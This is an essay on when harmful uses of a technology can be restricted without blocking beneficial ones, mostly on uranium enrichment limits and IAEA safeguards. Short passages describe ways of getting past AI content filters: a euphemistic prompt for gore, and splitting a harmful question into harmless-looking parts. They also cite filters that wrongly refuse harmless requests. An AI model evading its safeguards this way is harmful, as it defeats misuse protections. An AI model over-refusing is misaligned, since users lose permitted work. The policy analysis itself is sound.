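# Separating harmful from beneficial uses as a condition for restricting a technology

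## What does it mean to separate harmful uses from beneficial ones?

Most nuclear power stations run on uranium that contains about 5 percent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. That fuel cannot serve as a bomb because a chain reaction takes more material at lower enrichment, and at reactor grade, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the amount is too large for any practical weapon. A nuclear explosive becomes possible in theory at about 20 percent, as the physicist John Holdren explains in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026), and weapon designers prefer more than 90 percent. A government can therefore forbid weapon material but allow reactor fuel, and lose very little electricity.

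The harmful uses of encryption can't be separated from the beneficial ones, because the same mathematics protects a blackmailer's messages and a bank's transfers. Weakening it for one weakens it for the other. Human Rights Watch reports that officials in several countries have asked for a "back door", arguing that terrorists and other criminals use the encryption in ordinary phones and messaging services to hide. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier replies in *A 'Key' for Encryption, Even for Good Reasons, Weakens Security* that hackers, criminals and foreign governments would exploit the same weakness.

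A restriction that stops only the harmful uses of a technology needs little defence. If it also stops beneficial uses, rule-makers have to justify the loss, and every legitimate user has a reason to evade the restriction or lobby against it. Whether rule-makers can stop the harmful uses without the beneficial ones depends partly on the technology and partly on what exactly they prohibit.

### Dual use and separability

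A technology is dual-use when it has both beneficial and harmful applications. Older uses of the term are narrower. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) traces it to the US Office of Technology Assessment in the 1990s, which wanted a word for the peaceful uses of technologies behind weapons of mass destruction. In *Conceptualizing dual use* (2024), the philosopher Martin Hähnel places its origin in export control. *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, by Harris, Acton and Lin, points out that European and American export rules still contrast civilian with military use. The US National Academy of Sciences, writing about biology in 2004, contrasted human betterment with bioterrorism. The broad sense suits the question of restriction better because it also covers non-military harms such as drug trafficking and fraud.

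The broad sense of "dual use" fits nearly everything, because almost any substance, technique or facility has some malicious use. Sprinkle (2013) makes this point about biology in a review of *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security*. Calling a technology dual-use is therefore not enough to decide whether to restrict it. That decision depends on separability, the degree to which a restriction can stop harmful uses of a technology without stopping beneficial ones.

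Some writers rate the separability of whole technologies. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) classes nuclear technology as separable by enrichment, chemical and biological agents as partly separable, and AI as inseparable. Richard Danzig, a former US policymaker, compared nuclear technology to a genie that stands alone, and biological and chemical technologies to genies that are each Siamese twins with "one set of vital organs". The ordering is plausible, but a single rating for each technology leaves out too much. For example, a power reactor produces plutonium, which a state with a reprocessing plant can extract for weapons regardless of any limit on fuel enrichment. It makes more sense to treat separability as a property of a particular restriction, because the uses of one technology may be separable at one point but not at another.

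Separating harmful from beneficial uses is easily confused with two related ideas, distinguishability and excludability. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a harmful or military use from a civilian one. It is low for a fermenter, an example from the security magazine *War on the Rocks*, because the fermenter may hold beer, vaccines or a biological agent. Excludability is whether anyone can deny others access. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contrasts AI chips, which their holder can disconnect to shut out every other user, with data and algorithms, which anyone can easily copy once they are published.

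A technology can have some of the three properties and lack others. A manufacturer can refuse to sell a chip to a given country, but the refusal blocks that country's hospitals along with its secret police, so excludability is high and separability is low. DeepNude, a program that removes the clothing from pictures of people, has the opposite problem. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) gives it as an example of a capability that society should prefer not to exist. Its purpose is obvious without inspection, and a ban would sacrifice almost nothing of value, but no one can recall the copies that users have already downloaded.

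### Places to draw the line

Harris and colleagues discuss controlling the materials, equipment and knowledge involved in a dual-use technology. Anderljung and Hazell, writing about AI, add restrictions on what a product will do, who may have it and what they may do with it. A line between harmful and beneficial uses could be drawn at any of these points.

| Place | What the rule turns on | Example |
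|---|---|---|
| Material | Composition | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) puts uranium at 20 percent enrichment or more in a stricter class than reactor fuel. |
| Equipment | Type or performance of a machine | US export rules of 2022 covered AI chips for data centres and exempted gaming chips. |
| Product design | Built-in limits | Commercial drones carry "geofences", virtual boundaries at which they stop and hover. |
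| Knowledge | Publication or disclosure | A government can place a secrecy order on a patent. |
| User | Identity or record | An AI company can check customers against a list of known scammers. |
| Purpose | Declared or approved aim | A drug-discovery service could release highly toxic designs only for approved work on antidotes. |
| Conduct | What someone did | US law punishes breaking into a computer network, whatever the tool. |

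The top rows concern things and the bottom rows concern people, which reflects an old disagreement over what makes an item dangerous. Hähnel distinguishes a determinist view, on which the danger lies in the item's own properties, from an intentionalist view, on which almost any object becomes a weapon in the wrong hands. He favours a third, contextualist view, which borrows from both but gives most weight to the social setting. A rule about materials can largely separate harmful uses from beneficial ones if the determinists are right, but if the intentionalists are right, only rules about users, purposes and conduct can do so.

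The history of the insecticide Amiton supports the middle position. British developers turned it into a nerve agent, which was possible only because the compound was already toxic. But a case study by Caitriona McLeish and Brian Balmer found that the step took the active work of a network of government and private actors, as Michael Moodie recounts in the Arms Control Association's *Managing the Security Risks of Emerging Technologies*.

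Purpose usually makes a use harmful, but it is also the hardest thing to observe. Jonathan Tucker, who edited the volume containing the Amiton study, declined to make intent a standard element of his risk assessments because he would have had to speculate about motives without evidence. Moodie objected that simply presuming malice leaves out the factor that matters most. Both have a point, and rule-makers mostly avoid the dispute by using a measurable proxy for the harm, such as enrichment level, key length or the computing power used to train an AI model.

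### Two errors and the trade between them

A rule based on a proxy can fail by blocking or burdening legitimate use (over-restriction) or by failing to stop harmful use (leakage). A crude rule can do both. In 2023, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 refused a request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. Anderljung and Hazell note that a filter of this kind may also block "breast stroke", while someone who wants a gory picture can get around it by asking for a horse lying in a puddle of red liquid.

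Making such a filter stricter stops more harmful uses but also blocks more beneficial ones, and loosening it does the opposite. Only better information reduces both errors, and that information is often not in the request. A question about how to get into a computer network may come from a criminal or from the firm's own security staff. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) adds that an attacker can break a plainly harmful question into ordinary ones that each look like a student's, so some harmful use gets through even if the filter catches every openly dangerous request.

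Anderljung and Hazell argue that nearly every attempt to stop bad uses of AI also hinders good ones, a general problem they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They propose judging a restriction by the product of two ratios.

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

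Their written definition of the second ratio puts lost use on top, but their formula and their later praise for high ratios show that they meant the inverse. Multiplying the two ratios gives the harm prevented divided by the benefit lost. If the result is above 1, the restriction does more good than damage, before counting the cost of running it.

Suppose a service handles a million legitimate requests and 100 malicious ones, and each malicious request does 1,000 times as much harm as a legitimate one does good. The Value Ratio is 0.1. A filter that blocks 80 percent of the malicious requests and 4 percent of the legitimate ones has a Targetedness Ratio of 20, so the product of the two ratios is 2 and the filter is worth having. Yet it blocks 40,000 legitimate requests to stop 80 malicious ones, so a rule can be justified and still separate harmful uses from beneficial ones badly. If the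 filter blocked 10 percent of legitimate requests, the product would fall to 0.8 and the filter would no longer be worth having. When misuse is rare, a small change in over-restriction can determine whether a rule is justified.

The tradeoff between preventing harmful uses and preserving beneficial ones tends to worsen the earlier a restriction applies. Someone who misuses a technology first acquires a capability, then uses it to do harm, and then may face consequences. At the first stage, nobody yet knows what the person will do. *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, by Anderljung and Hazell, gives the example of forbidding a language model to write anything about violence, which restricts novelists as well as thugs. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) warns that removing virology from a model may hinder students and scientists who fight disease, as well as bioterrorists. Punishment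 can take account of what actually happened, which is one reason police forces spend more effort on solving crimes than on pre-empting them.

This is only a tendency. An invisible watermark in AI-generated pictures applies at the first stage and barely affects honest users. The limit on uranium enrichment applies long before anyone assembles a weapon, and most reactors run on uranium enriched below it. How early a restriction applies seems to matter less than whether something observable at that stage reliably accompanies the harm. Blunt restrictions can still be acceptable. Anderljung and Hazell accept early restrictions where the possible harm is severe or later remedies are weak. They use nuclear weapons as an example of weak later remedies, because defending against one in flight is so difficult.

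### Five tests for a line

No established theory sets out when a line separates harmful uses from beneficial ones well. The closest forerunner is Tucker's 2012 volume, whose contributors rated 14 emerging biological and chemical technologies. They judged how governable each was by its maturity, the number of disciplines it combined, whether it consisted more of hardware or of information, its rate of advance and its international spread. Only one technology, miniature devices for making chemicals, scored high on both danger and governability. Moodie wondered whether a different panel of equal expertise would have reached the same scores, and the same doubt applies to the five questions below, which are a working list. They are narrower than Tucker's because they concern a particular line rather than a whole technology.

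1. Can the line be measured?
2. Does most useful activity fall on the permitted side?
3. Is it slow or costly to get from the permitted side to harm?
4. Are substitutes scarce?
5. Does the line stay meaningful as technology advances?

A laboratory can measure the uranium-235 in a sample, and a customs officer can count chips. Talent is much harder to quantify, and intent is harder still. But something that can be measured precisely may not be what matters. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* recommends that policymakers focus on computing power partly because it is so easy to quantify, but concedes that the amount used in training is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

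Uranium does well on the second test because the reactors that generate most nuclear electricity use fuel enriched to around 5 percent, far below the 20 percent line, although some advanced designs work best close to it. Biology does worse because, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) observes, a system that can identify a harmful biological mechanism can often identify a therapy too. In those cases, no line separates the useful work from the dangerous work.

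The third test is about time and effort. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else prepared would need 3 to 12 months to turn uranium enriched below 20 percent into finished metal parts for a weapon, compared with 7 to 10 days if it started with highly enriched metal. Those months give inspectors a chance to notice. The process is shorter than one might expect from the percentages, because by Holdren's calculation about 71 percent of the enrichment work for a bomb is already done at 5 percent. MegaSyn, a drug discovery program that normally penalises toxic molecules, was much faster to convert. In 2021 two researchers reversed that preference by swapping a 1 and a 0, ran the program for a few hours on a 2015 MacBook, and had a list of more than 40,000 toxins, some with a higher predicted lethality than the nerve agent VX. Someone would still have to synthesise the toxins, so Anderljung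 and Hazell think checks on chemical suppliers probably matter more than any limit on the software.

MegaSyn also does poorly on the fourth test. Its makers built it from public data and public software, so others could have built their own version even if the makers had withheld theirs. Plutonium can substitute for highly enriched uranium, but a bomb-maker needs a reactor and a reprocessing plant to get it, and Holdren considers reprocessing more demanding and harder to hide than enrichment. A single manufacturer makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips.

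Some lines between harmful and beneficial uses last longer than others. The proportion of uranium-235 that a bomb needs depends on physics, and enrichment technology has changed little in concept for decades, as Sprinkle notes, whereas the dual-use problems of biology keep multiplying. The line drawn by the American chip rules is more vulnerable to technical change. The rules exempted gaming chips to avoid affecting gamers, but consumer chips keep growing more powerful, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that they could come to serve the purposes the controls were meant to block. Regulators would then have to choose between extending the controls to gamers and allowing access to the computing power they wanted to restrict.

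## How was the enrichment line for uranium drawn, and how firm is it?

The 20 percent line between low-enriched uranium (LEU) and highly enriched uranium (HEU) dates from 1954, when an American official had to choose a fuel for exported reactors. He wanted the reactors to perform well without giving buyers material for a bomb, and he settled on 20 percent enrichment as a compromise. He also attached a condition, which his successors dropped. The figure is now part of international practice, but physicists disagree about whether it is too high.

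### Enrichment and what each level is for

Natural uranium is 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235. These are isotopes, atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. When a neutron strikes uranium-235, the nucleus readily splits and releases two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. Uranium-238 mostly absorbs neutrons without splitting, so a higher proportion of it makes a chain reaction harder to sustain.

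Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 by removing uranium-238. The two isotopes react almost identically, so plants separate them by their very small difference in mass rather than by chemistry. They turn the uranium into a gas and spin it in centrifuges, where the heavier molecules drift outward and the gas near the axis becomes slightly richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge enriches the gas so little that operators link hundreds or thousands of them in chains.

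High-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) falls between ordinary reactor fuel and weapon material. It is enriched to between 10 and 20 percent, although some organisations start the range at 5. Some research reactors use fuel near the top of this range, and many planned advanced reactors would too. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., China Expand Uranium Enrichment* (2026), more highly enriched fuel can allow a reactor to have a smaller core and run longer between refuellings, depending on the design.

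### The work already done in reactor fuel

When uranium has been enriched to 5 percent uranium-235 for reactor fuel, 71 percent of the work needed to bring it to 93 percent for weapons is already done. Holdren calculates that figure in separative work units (SWU), the standard measure of the effort needed to enrich uranium. He assumes that the plant starts with natural uranium and discards waste containing 0.3 percent uranium-235.

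A kilogram at 5 percent then takes 11.75 kilograms of natural uranium and 7.29 SWU. A kilogram at 93 percent takes 232 kilograms of natural uranium and about 202 SWU. Now suppose the plant starts from reactor fuel instead. It needs 19.7 kilograms of 5 percent material for each kilogram at 93 percent, and only 58 SWU of further work. Producing those 19.7 kilograms had already taken 19.7 × 7.29 = 143.6 SWU, so the share of the work complete at 5 percent is

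143.6 ÷ (143.6 + 58.0) = 71 percent.

Iran has enriched uranium to 60 percent. Making one kilogram at 93 percent from that material takes 1.55 kilograms of feed and 5.3 separative work units (SWU), and 97 percent of the enrichment work needed to reach 93 percent is already done. At the 20 percent line, the same formula puts the share at about 90 percent.

| Uranium-235 | Main use | Uranium-238 atoms per atom of uranium-235 | Share of the work for 93 percent already done |
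|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 percent | Heavy-water reactors | 142 | None |
| 5 percent | Most power reactors | 19 | 71 percent |
| Just under 20 percent | Some research and advanced reactors | 4 | About 90 percent |
| 60 percent | Highest level reported in Iran | 0.7 | 97 percent |
| 93 percent | Weapons | Less than 0.1 | All |

The third column explains the fourth because enriching uranium means removing unwanted atoms, and nearly all of them are gone by the time the uranium reaches 20 percent. Although the line is far below a weapon's concentration, reaching it takes most of the work of enriching uranium for a weapon. A country that makes its own fuel can therefore do most of the enrichment for a bomb without exceeding any limit on enrichment level.

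The line is much firmer for the many countries that import enriched uranium than for the few that produce it. A country that imports its fuel has no centrifuges, and it would need them even for the last tenth of the enrichment work.

The size of an enrichment plant doesn't reveal its purpose either, because fuelling a power reactor takes far more enrichment work than making a bomb. Holdren estimates that one large power reactor needs about 146,000 SWU a year, the output of some 2,900 modern commercial centrifuges, and that the same machines could enrich enough uranium for well over a dozen bombs. Before the American strikes of June 2025, Iran could produce an estimated 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year. That was too little to fuel its one power reactor, which runs on fuel from Russia, but more than enough for a weapons programme.

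### The memorandum of 1954

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, a policy known as Atoms for Peace. The US government planned to export research reactors, and a National Security Council directive of August 1954 required their fuel to be "of less than weapons grade". Nobody had officially defined that phrase. Brown and Glaser, in *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium* (2016), trace the definition to a memorandum by Lawrence Hafstad, director of reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission.

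Hafstad, who had information from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, considered uranium enriched up to 10 percent "safe in any quantity". He thought a weapon would "require the utmost ingenuity" at between 10 and 20 percent, but he did not rule it out. He therefore recommended a cap on the total that any one country could hold in that range, with tighter limits at higher enrichment.

Hafstad could have avoided the need for a cap by setting the limit at 10 percent, but he chose 20 percent largely for the sake of research reactors. The American ones ran on weapon-grade fuel, and a foreign version running on 20 percent fuel would need only 20 to 25 percent more uranium-235. He expected the foreign version to be almost as useful and to cost little more.

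The cap on each country's uranium was the first limit to fail. Hafstad had assumed that most buyers would want very small reactors and could manage with fuel enriched to 10 percent or less. Instead, American firms sold several larger reactors, and Brown and Glaser calculate that just one of these could strain a country's allowance, especially once it needed fresh fuel and its spent fuel piled up on site. In 1958 the United States also dropped the 20 percent enrichment limit and began to export weapon-grade fuel.

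The United States and the Soviet Union both used research reactors to build alliances, according to *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025) from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts. Between them they sent weapon-grade fuel to about forty countries that had no nuclear weapons. After India's first nuclear test in 1974, the United States revived the 20 percent limit for new exports, but nobody revived the cap. Later programmes converted older reactors to fuel just below the 20 percent limit.

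By then 20 percent had also become the line below which the IAEA classes uranium as "indirect use material", which a state would have to process further before it could make an explosive. Hafstad had wanted the cap because he did not believe this was true of uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent.

American domestic rules changed similarly. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) report in *The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium* that the Atomic Energy Commission came to exempt any quantity below 20 percent from its security rules for domestic users, and that its successor as regulator adopted the same limit in 1979. The detailed reasons remain classified. Kemp and colleagues suggest that regulators saw little danger because a research reactor held so little HALEU. The industry panel that shaped the commission's approach also expected most future reactors to run on plutonium,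 a far more attractive bomb material, so the added risk from HALEU may have seemed trivial.

### The dispute over HALEU

Neither assumption fits the reactors that companies now want to build. Uranium proved plentiful and cheaper to use than plutonium, and many of the new designs would hold far more HALEU than a research reactor does. Maize's *Nuclear industry, academics duel over HALEU and weapons* reports that two American projects, TerraPower's Natrium and Oklo's much smaller Aurora, plan to use fuel enriched to an average of 18.5 percent and to 19.75 percent, respectively.

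Kemp and colleagues argue that a single reactor of this kind may contain enough material for a weapon, and that the practical lower limit for weapons is about 12 percent enrichment. They ask for a new study by the US weapons laboratories, with an independent review, and for a limit of 10 to 12 percent on power reactor fuel. If operators keep using richer fuel, they want that fuel placed under the strictest class of physical protection, which requires guards to prevent theft. The current class for HALEU is meant only to detect theft early.

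Edwin Lyman, who co-wrote that article, has since developed the security proposal. Existing rules never put HALEU in the strictest class, however much a site holds. *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (Lyman 2025) proposes a threshold quantity above which HALEU would be in that class. This would restore Hafstad's idea that the danger of uranium between 10 and 20 percent depends on how much of it is in one place.

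The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body, rejected the case for a lower limit. It argued that research reactors have used HALEU for more than 60 years with no evidence that anyone tried to divert it. It considers a HALEU weapon extremely difficult to make, and impossible with some types of fuel. It also objected to the United States changing an international threshold alone, and criticized Kemp and colleagues for calling for a study while prescribing its result.

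Kemp, Lyman and their co-author Frank von Hippel replied that the record comes from a time when quantities were small. That seems right, because sixty uneventful years with research reactors are weak evidence about power reactors that hold much more material. The objection to acting alone is also weaker than it sounds. The threshold began as an American export rule and later lost its main safeguard, although the society credits the international community with setting it after careful study of the risks.

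A better objection is that a lower limit would harm some reactor designs. Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, point out that fast reactors, which do not slow their neutrons down, need enrichment above 12 percent if they run on uranium. A lower limit would either end these designs or push them towards plutonium, which might leave the world no safer. Some of the smallest high-temperature reactors would also become unviable. Kemp and colleagues had predicted "only modest economic consequences" for many designs, but Cosgrove and Read traced that claim to the proceedings of a workshop on microreactors, which contained little about enrichment.

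The two sides even disagree about the 1984 congressional testimony of J. Carson Mark, who had led the weapons design division at Los Alamos. Kemp and colleagues cite him as confirming that uranium enriched to as little as 10 percent can be used in weapons. Cosgrove and Read quote his qualification that such a weapon was possible "on paper" and that the penalties were "quite tremendous".

Lowering the line would add little to the work of turning reactor fuel into weapon-grade uranium. By the SWU formula, about 85 percent of that work is already done at 12 percent enrichment, compared with 90 percent at 20. The case for moving the line therefore depends mainly on whether anyone could make a weapon from HALEU without enriching it further, which outsiders cannot settle without classified information. While that question is open, Lyman's quantity threshold is easier to defend, because it would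 add guards and costs without ruling out any reactor design. But it would not restrain a government that wanted to misuse its own fuel.

In the National Academies' *Nonproliferation Implications and Security Risks* (2023), a committee found that wider use of HALEU could increase the risks. It recommended an assessment by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, alongside an international effort. In January 2025 the agency's head, Jill Hruby, wrote in a public letter that it was "finalizing plans" to commission a study from the National Academies. IPFM expected the study to survive the change of administration that month. Neither the NNSA nor the National Academies appears to have announced a start, a result or a cancellation since then, although Hruby noted that reports on the subject are largely classified.

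Meanwhile, Centrus Energy has been making HALEU at a demonstration plant in Ohio since October 2023, according to the World Nuclear Association's *High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium (HALEU)*. In January 2026 the US Department of Energy awarded two companies $900 million each to develop domestic supplies. One of them, General Matter, has begun preparing its site for HALEU and plans to seek permission to produce it in 2027, the Arms Control Association reports, while the American rules for making, moving and using the fuel commercially are still incomplete. Each reactor that engineers design around 19.75 percent makes a lower limit harder to adopt, so delay favours the existing line whatever the study might find.

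### Three limits at once in the Iran deal

A limit on enrichment level gives little warning by itself, so the negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran added limits on its stockpile and centrifuges. Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China that for 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and stockpile no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium in the form of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use. For the first 10 years, it would also enrich with no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest type.

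The limits work together because the time a state needs to produce weapon-grade uranium is roughly the remaining enrichment work divided by the work its centrifuges can do in a year. Nearly two-thirds of the work is already done at 3.67 percent, so a large stock at that level would have cut the remaining effort from 202 separative work units (SWU) per kilogram of weapon-grade uranium to about 72. The cap on the stockpile kept this saving small, because Iran would soon have run out of enriched feed and had to start again with natural uranium.

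The cap on centrifuges limited how fast Iran could enrich uranium. Holdren puts the output of Iran's oldest machines at 0.8 to 1 separative work units (SWU) a year each, so the 5,060 allowed could deliver 4,000 to 5,000 SWU a year, less than a tenth of Iran's capacity before the 2025 strikes. The US government estimated that the deal lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb from two or three months to at least a year.

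Dropping any one of the three limits would have made the other two much less effective. For example, with enough uranium enriched to 60 percent to feed them, the same centrifuges could have produced weapon-grade uranium almost 40 times as fast as from natural uranium.

The deal blocked little civilian activity, partly because Iran happened to have only one power reactor, which Russia fuelled. One large reactor needs about 30 times the enrichment work the permitted centrifuges could supply, so a country that planned to fuel its own power stations could not have accepted the same terms.

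Iran kept to the limits for about a year after the United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018. It began to exceed them in 2019, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent. After two rounds of military strikes, the two governments signed a memorandum in June 2026 that, according to Goldschmidt, left a final deal to be negotiated.

### How much of the line is negotiable

In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich argues that thresholds between peaceful and dangerous uses emerge from political, legal and technical negotiation, not from the technology alone. She adds that governments adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable ones. She disagrees with writers who compare nuclear technology with AI and often say that nuclear technology has a hard line between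 the two uses.

Much of the history of uranium limits supports her. The United States adopted a 20 percent limit with a cap, dropped both, and brought back only the limit, although the physics of uranium had not changed. The acceptable level also depends on who is enriching. *Balancing global uranium enrichment needs and proliferation risks* (Mintz and Sharp, 2026) notes that the Trump administration has insisted on zero enrichment in Iran while apparently tolerating the spread of the technology elsewhere. Since centrifuges work the same way in every country, this difference reflects trust in particular governments.

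"Negotiation" overstates what happened in 1954, when an American official weighed reactor performance against risk and no foreign government had a say. Physics also narrows the choice more than Röhrlich's account implies, because ordinary reactor fuel cannot serve as a bomb and uranium enriched above 90 percent can. Between those levels, a weapon becomes gradually more practical as enrichment rises, with no natural step at 10, 12 or 20 percent, so officials have to pick a number.

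The line could be imprecise for decades because the most common power reactors happen to run on fuel at the safe end of the range. Apart from some research reactors, very little civilian activity took place near 20 percent, so it hardly mattered if the line was slightly too high. A large fleet of HALEU reactors would put commercial fuel right beside the line, and an error of a few percentage points would then matter a great deal.

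## What can inspectors verify at declared nuclear sites?

A limit on enrichment means little unless outsiders can check it. The IAEA does this for most countries under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to make them and to let the agency verify the promise. In return they kept the right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, which many governments read as covering enrichment plants and reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from spent fuel. The treaty sets no ceiling on enrichment, so a country may produce material usable in a bomb, provided it declares the material and lets inspectors account for it.

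The line therefore runs between declared and undeclared work, and honest users lose little. The standard agreement between a state and the agency forbids "undue interference" in peaceful nuclear activities and protects commercial secrets. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) quotes these clauses in a set of slides and treats them as a reason to expect little from inspections, since the agency's founding statute also commits it to spreading nuclear energy. The clauses keep over-restriction low, but how much leakage they allow depends on what inspectors can measure.

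### From the declaration to the Security Council

Safeguards, the agency's system of accounting, monitoring and inspection, begin with a declaration. The state sends the agency the design of each nuclear facility and regular reports on the material inside. The original rule normally required the design of a new facility 180 days before nuclear material first arrived there. A later rule, modified Code 3.1, requires it as soon as the government decides to build, so a state can no longer build most of a plant in secret without breaching its obligations.

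The operator of the plant then keeps accounts, as a bank does. At the end of each period, workers measure everything on the site and compare the result with the books:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Inspectors audit a site's nuclear material records, take their own measurements and compare the building with its declared design. With perfect measurement and no theft, the difference between the recorded and measured amounts of material would be zero. Between visits, inspectors rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. An unbroken record of this kind, which the International Atomic Energy Agency calls "continuity of knowledge", spares them from measuring everything again at each visit. If the record breaks, they have to locate the material and measure it again.

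The agency's director general reports the findings to its 35-country Board of Governors. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) explains that if the board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it must tell all member states, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The agency can't force its way into a building, and only governments can impose serious penalties.

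### How much, and how soon

Inspectors cannot pursue every missing gram, so the agency set a "significant quantity" for each kind of material, roughly the amount a state would need for one bomb. It also set a goal for how quickly inspectors should detect its loss. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) lists the figures.

| Material | Significant quantity | Detect within |
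|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium still in spent fuel | 8 kg, or about two fuel assemblies | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

The deadlines are longer for material that needs more work before it can go into a weapon. But a well-prepared state would need only 7 to 10 days to make weapon parts from highly enriched metal, so an inspector could meet the one-month goal and still be too late.

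The quantities that inspectors try to detect may also be too large. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that a simple fission weapon needs less than 8 kg of plutonium at every yield and level of skill considered. If those estimates are right, a state could take enough plutonium for a bomb without reaching the amount that inspectors are trying to detect.

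### The limits of measurement

At a power reactor, inspectors can count the fuel because it arrives and leaves in solid assemblies. Enrichment, reprocessing and fuel-making plants handle gases, liquids and powders, which workers have to weigh and sample. *Unsafeguardable Enriching Uranium and Reprocessing Spent Fuel* ranks these plants as the hardest for the agency to safeguard.

If a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 percent, its annual accounts are uncertain by 80 kg, ten times the significant quantity. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this argument in 1990 about a plant that Japan was planning at Rokkasho. Fifteen years later, Lyman reviewed the analysis and found that the agency's detection goals had not changed and that inspectors still could not meet them at such plants.

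The 80 kg actually understates the difficulty. Measurement errors vary from year to year, so an inspector needs a shortfall well above the typical error before concluding that material has gone. The agency used to calculate the smallest loss it could expect to detect as

E = 3.29 × σ × A

where σ is the relative measurement error and A is the amount of plutonium handled between two full inventories. The factor 3.29 comes from requiring a 95 percent chance of detecting a real loss and no more than a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. For the plant above, E is 3.29 × 0.01 × 8,000, or 263 kg. Miller's figure for Rokkasho, which would handle slightly less plutonium, was 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities.

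If inspectors accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each year, they would set the alarm for this plant at a shortfall of about 132 kg. If someone removed 8 kg in a year, the chance of an alarm would rise only to about 6 percent. To catch 95 percent of such thefts, inspectors would have to set the alarm so low that it went off in about 94 percent of years with no theft.

Lyman thinks the agency should accept more false alarms, as air travellers have since 2001. That would help only slightly here. Even with a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, the smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect would be about 200 kg. By the same formula, reliably detecting a loss of 8 kg would require measurements about 33 times as precise, or a full inventory roughly every 11 days instead of once a year.

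Plant operators tried to solve this by estimating the stock continuously from instruments in the process. In 2001 the operator of Thorp, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England, declared such a system fully operational in a joint paper with officials of Euratom, the European inspectorate. Four years later a pipe at Thorp leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium, and the loss went unnoticed for eight months. The plant's accountants noticed it before any safety alarm went off, but the goal was to detect such a loss within one month. The operator then said that it had never designed its accounts to track material in near real time.

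By 1994, the operator of a fuel plant at Tokai, Japan, could not account for about 69 kg of plutonium. Most of it was probably dust stuck inside the equipment, but measurements of the dust were uncertain by about 15 percent, or some 10 kg, so inspectors could not rule out the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb. They asked the operator to cut the equipment open, but it refused until an American campaign group made the discrepancy public. The clean-up then took two years and cost $100 million.

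No one showed that plutonium had gone to a weapon in any of the cases Lyman describes. Inspectors can't tell from such accounts whether a single bomb's worth of missing plutonium is dust or was stolen, and the question can stay open for years. Seals and cameras partly make up for this weakness because a thief still has to get the plutonium out of the building. The Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project's *IAEA Cannot Safeguard Nuclear Facilities against Theft, Diversion of Bomb-Grade Material* (2014) nevertheless announced a study finding that the agency still could not confidently detect the removal of many bombs' worth of material from fuel plants in time. Few countries have large plants of this kind, however, and the accounts are much more reliable at ordinary reactors, where inspectors count fuel assemblies.

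An enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel normally contains no material usable in a bomb, so a small error in its accounts matters less than at a plant that holds such material. The greater danger is that the operator rearranges the centrifuges to enrich uranium further, or sends uranium to a second plant that the government has kept secret.

### Iraq and the undeclared sites

Even if the accounts at a declared site are accurate, inspectors cannot tell from them whether a country has undeclared sites. *Nonproliferation, Safeguards, and Export Controls*, a set of course slides, lists several routes to a bomb and notes that traditional safeguards could detect only one of them, the diversion of material from a declared facility. Iraq took another route by joining the treaty, accepting inspections of its declared reactors and building an enrichment programme in secret.

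Inspectors uncovered the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave them far wider powers. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that the agency's inspectors had been visiting regularly. Their routine inspections covered the declared reactors and fuel there but not the undeclared buildings nearby.

The agency's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an optional supplementary agreement. States that accept it must also report activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuge parts. Inspectors may visit undeclared locations at short notice and take swabs, which can reveal traces of uranium long after the material is gone. The protocol is in force in about 140 states.

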